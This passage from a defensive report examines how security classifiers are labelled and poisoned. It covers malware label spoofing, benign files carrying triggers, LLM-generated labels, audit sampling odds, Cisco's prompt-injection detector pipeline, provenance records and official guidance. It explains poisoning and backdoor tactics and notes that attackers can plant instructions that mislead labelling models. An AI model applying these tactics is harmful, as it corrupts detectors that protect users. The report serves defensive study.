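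At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews, 77% with an average of ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. With 80 reviews a day by people who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs, it caught 82%. When the researchers instead reviewed the programs the detector was least sure about, it caught 17 percentage points less malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

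At ten minutes each, 80 reviews a day take about 13 hours, or less than two working days for one analyst. However, the dataset averaged only about 1,200 new programs a day, so the reviewers saw roughly 7% of them. Reviewing the same share of Kaspersky's 500,000 malicious files a day would mean about 33,000 daily reviews. Miller and colleagues suggest that a company could train on a random subset instead, since their own sample was only about 1% of what VirusTotal received.

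The researchers simulated human reviewers in this experiment by revealing labels based on antivirus scans from at least eight months later. If the antivirus engines were still wrong by then, both the simulated expert and the test were wrong too.

They also did not test poisoning, and their design has two apparent weaknesses. The system sends reviewers only programs that the antivirus engines did not detect, so a harmless program with a spoofed label would never reach a reviewer. The system also gives a training weight of ten to any program that a reviewer calls benign. An attacker could build harmless programs that look suspicious and carry a trigger, wait for a reviewer to label them correctly, and benefit from the extra weight.

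### Looking where the model is confident

Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach (2017) designed *ILAB*, a labelling system for intrusion detection, to find malicious families that a model misclassifies as benign with high confidence.

With ILAB, an expert labels examples in batches of 100. Ten are the examples whose classification is least certain. To choose the other 90, ILAB sorts the data into families and picks some examples that fit their family well and some that fit it badly. The badly fitting ones may belong to a family that nobody has labelled yet. Like the drift detectors that some malware detectors use, ILAB searches both the examples that the model classifies as benign and those it classifies as malicious.

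The researchers tested it on 120 million connection records from one working day at the edge of a real network, involving 463,913 outside addresses. They started with 70 obvious scans, in which somebody probes a network for weaknesses, and 70 normal addresses. The expert checked these labels by hand to avoid poisoning the model. By labelling another 1,000 addresses, 0.2% of the total, the expert found slower and stealthier scans, attempts to flood the network, and harmless oddities such as misconfigured machines.

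The expert never waited more than 40 seconds for a new batch, whereas an older method took more than ten minutes per batch on a public dataset of about 75,000 connections.

The project shows that one expert can explore a large dataset quickly, but Beaugnon and colleagues do not report how well a detector trained on these labels performed. They also assume nobody is trying to mislead the system. ILAB divides its search evenly among known families, so an attacker might send traffic that looks like dozens of new families and leave fewer reviews for the one that matters.

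### When more labels do not help

A language model can supply many more labels than an expert, but the extra labels may add nothing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tested this in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. Their classifier takes a public description of a software vulnerability and predicts which attack techniques from the standard ATT&CK catalogue the vulnerability makes possible. They had expert labels for 1,207 vulnerabilities.

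An openly available language model with 122 billion parameters labelled more vulnerabilities, taking about 1.4 minutes for each on a server with two powerful graphics processors, or roughly a day for a thousand. Its agreement with the experts, measured as an F1 score, was only 0.39.

The next table shows how the classifier performed on expert-labelled vulnerabilities it had not seen. The middle column is the share of the experts' techniques that appeared among the classifier's top five suggestions. The last column is an average F1 score that weights rare and common techniques equally.

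| Training examples | Found in top five | Average over techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 243 from experts | 0.556 | 0.114 |
| 972 from experts | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| 972 from experts, 297 from the model | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| 972 from experts, 984 from the model | 0.651 | 0.151 |

Expert labels kept improving the classifier, while the model's labels brought no reliable gain and made the classifier worse at recognising rare techniques. Rare threats are often the reason for wanting more labels.

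Bonhomme and Dulaunoy needed several attempts to establish this. A single comparison suggested the extra labels did harm, and an average over five runs suggested they helped, but the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. They had been choosing the best of 40 saved versions of each classifier by its score on a small test set, so chance affected every result, and three identical runs differed by nearly 0.05. For the results above, they chose the best version using separate data. Noise of that size could also hide the effect of a small poisoning attack.

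A language model's labels can still be useful. GPT-4's labels were good enough to train CommandSans, though hand checks there found fewer than 5% of samples mislabelled. Matching vulnerabilities to techniques is also partly subjective, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that human analysts often agree with one another no better than the model's labels matched the experts'.

A company can measure agreement on a sample before it pays for thousands of labels, but the sample needs to be large enough. The same model's agreement score was 0.465 on 30 vulnerabilities and 0.392 on 121.

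### How many files to check

If m of a company's N training files are poisoned and reviewers check n files at random, the chance that they find at least one poisoned file is about

> 1 − (1 − rn/N)ᵐ,

where r is the chance that a reviewer who sees a poisoned file recognises it as such.

The training set in the label-spoofing experiments had about 32,900 files. The table gives the chance that a company checking 500 files from a set that size would find at least one poisoned file, if the set contained either the five copies of TikTok from the targeted attack or 329 poisoned files (1% of the set).

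| Poisoned files | Reviewer always recognises them | Recognises 80% | Recognises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 329 | 99% | 98% | 39% |

To have a 95% chance of including one of the five copies, the company would have to check about 14,800 files. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 2,500 hours of work.

Recognising poisoned samples may be the harder part. A reviewer who opens an app with a spoofed label will find real malware inside it and see that 13 engines flagged it as malicious, and may well agree with them. A reviewer who checks only labels will also approve every harmless program that carries a trigger.

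A clean audit can also miss labelling errors. If reviewers find no errors in 500 files, the true error rate could still be 0.6%, or nearly 200 files in this dataset.

Checking the labels most at risk can find small attacks that the company has anticipated. Suppose 1,000 of the apps labelled "malicious" closely resemble popular legitimate apps, and all five copies of TikTok are among them. Checking 500 of those 1,000 gives a 97% chance of including at least one copy, compared with 7% for a random check across the whole dataset. But an attacker who knows how the company chooses which apps to check can target a less popular app.

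The company could therefore divide its 500 checks. Checking 400 files from the risky group would still give it a 92% chance of including at least one of the five copies. Checking another 100 files chosen at random from the whole dataset would give it a 63% chance of including at least one of 329 poisoned files, wherever they were.

Limiting how many files each contributor can supply works best against large attacks. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 66 accounts to place 329 files, but only one to place five. The limit assumes that the company can tell contributors apart, which is difficult when anyone can open a new account or sign an app with a new certificate. A limit on near-copies, like the one in *EMBER2024*, does not require knowing who sent the files.

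### Combining several labellers

Companies can also use several kinds of labeller and save human review for doubtful cases. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Cisco in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*. The system's detectors examine text going into and out of language models and block attacks such as prompt injection.

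For each text, a database collects labels from several language models, human labels, matches with known attack patterns, and any label from the original source. The system combines these into one label for training and testing. People review a sample of the detections and near misses, giving more attention to texts that are risky, unfamiliar or likely to affect customers. They also check whether the automatic labels are starting to diverge from human judgement.

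Swanda and colleagues give no figures for label accuracy. They explain that labels for harmless texts must be especially accurate, because these labels are unusable if their error rate exceeds the false positive rate a company can accept.

How much a majority vote reduces labelling errors depends on whether the labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose three labellers each get 5% of harmless texts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If all three mislabel the same 3% of texts and their other mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong 3.1% of the time. Both error rates are far too high for a detector that needs a false positive rate of 0.1%.

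The sources in Cisco's system probably share some failures. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and all of them read any instructions that an attacker puts into an item. The system also collects every relevant public dataset it can find, and some may contain labels that a language model produced. Human reviewers are more independent, but the system partly chooses what they see. If all the models give an item the same wrong label with high confidence, a reviewer may never see it.

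A company could measure how often two or more labelling sources make the same mistake by having people label a random sample without seeing the other labels, then comparing the results. This would cover only ordinary errors, so to estimate the risk from an attacker, the company would also have to include texts written to mislead the models.

As a further safeguard, Cisco first runs a new version of a detector alongside the old one without letting it block anything. Analysts compare the two versions' verdicts before customers gradually switch over. This should reveal a sudden rise in false alarms, but probably not a targeted attack.

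### Recording where labels come from

A company that discovers a bad source needs to know which files and labels came from it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recorded the origin of every label, and for labels from the language model they also kept the model's name and the explanation it generated. This let them remove the model's labels after finding that those labels didn't help.

The researchers also kept a third kind of label separate. Public tables link types of software weakness to attack techniques, and a program can use these links to label vulnerabilities at almost no cost. The program labelled 88% of 39,156 vulnerabilities, but it assigned one obscure technique to 53% of those it labelled. Mixing these labels with the experts' would have made them hard to separate later.

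Self-labelling detectors need more detailed records, because deleting a poisoned file does not correct the wrong labels that a detector assigned after training on it. To find those labels, the company has to know which version of the detector assigned each label and which files that version had trained on.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on such records. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a database that people can add to but not silently change, in which whoever makes a revision signs it digitally. The company should verify the database before every training run, and stop and investigate if the check fails.

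The agencies also recommend storing a cryptographic hash of each file, so that anyone who downloads the file can compare its hash with the stored one and discard the file if they differ. This matters for public datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files, because an attacker can buy an expired address and replace what is there. The agencies estimate that gaining enough control over some datasets to poison them can cost as little as $60.

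Hashes and signatures protect data after a company has collected it. An app with a spoofed label passes these checks because nobody altered it after it arrived, and the antivirus engines did return the verdicts behind its label.

### What official guidance and the law require

The agencies wrote their advice mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice. In addition to record-keeping, the agencies recommend that people who use data from the open web trust an item only if it appears in many places. Like antivirus votes, this check works only if the sources do not copy one another.

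Some of the agencies' advice fits poisoned security data badly. They suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance more likely reflects drift, and an abrupt one an attack. But a targeted attack or a backdoor may not change ordinary performance at all, and a sudden wave of new malware can lower it without any poisoning. The agencies themselves warn that subtle changes can look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model.

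NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes how attackers can poison malware training data by submitting files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures then determine the labels. NIST recommends cleaning the data, restricting access to it, and recording and verifying its origin, but calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. Restricting access can stop an intruder or a dishonest employee, but not an outsider whose files the company deliberately collects. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

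Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act does not specify which measures to use or limit how many labels may be wrong.

Most malware detectors probably fall outside this article. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but its recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, the duty falls mainly on the provider. The law firm Cooley says the Act applies to providers worldwide if they place AI systems on the EU market.

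The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it a few days before that date. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.
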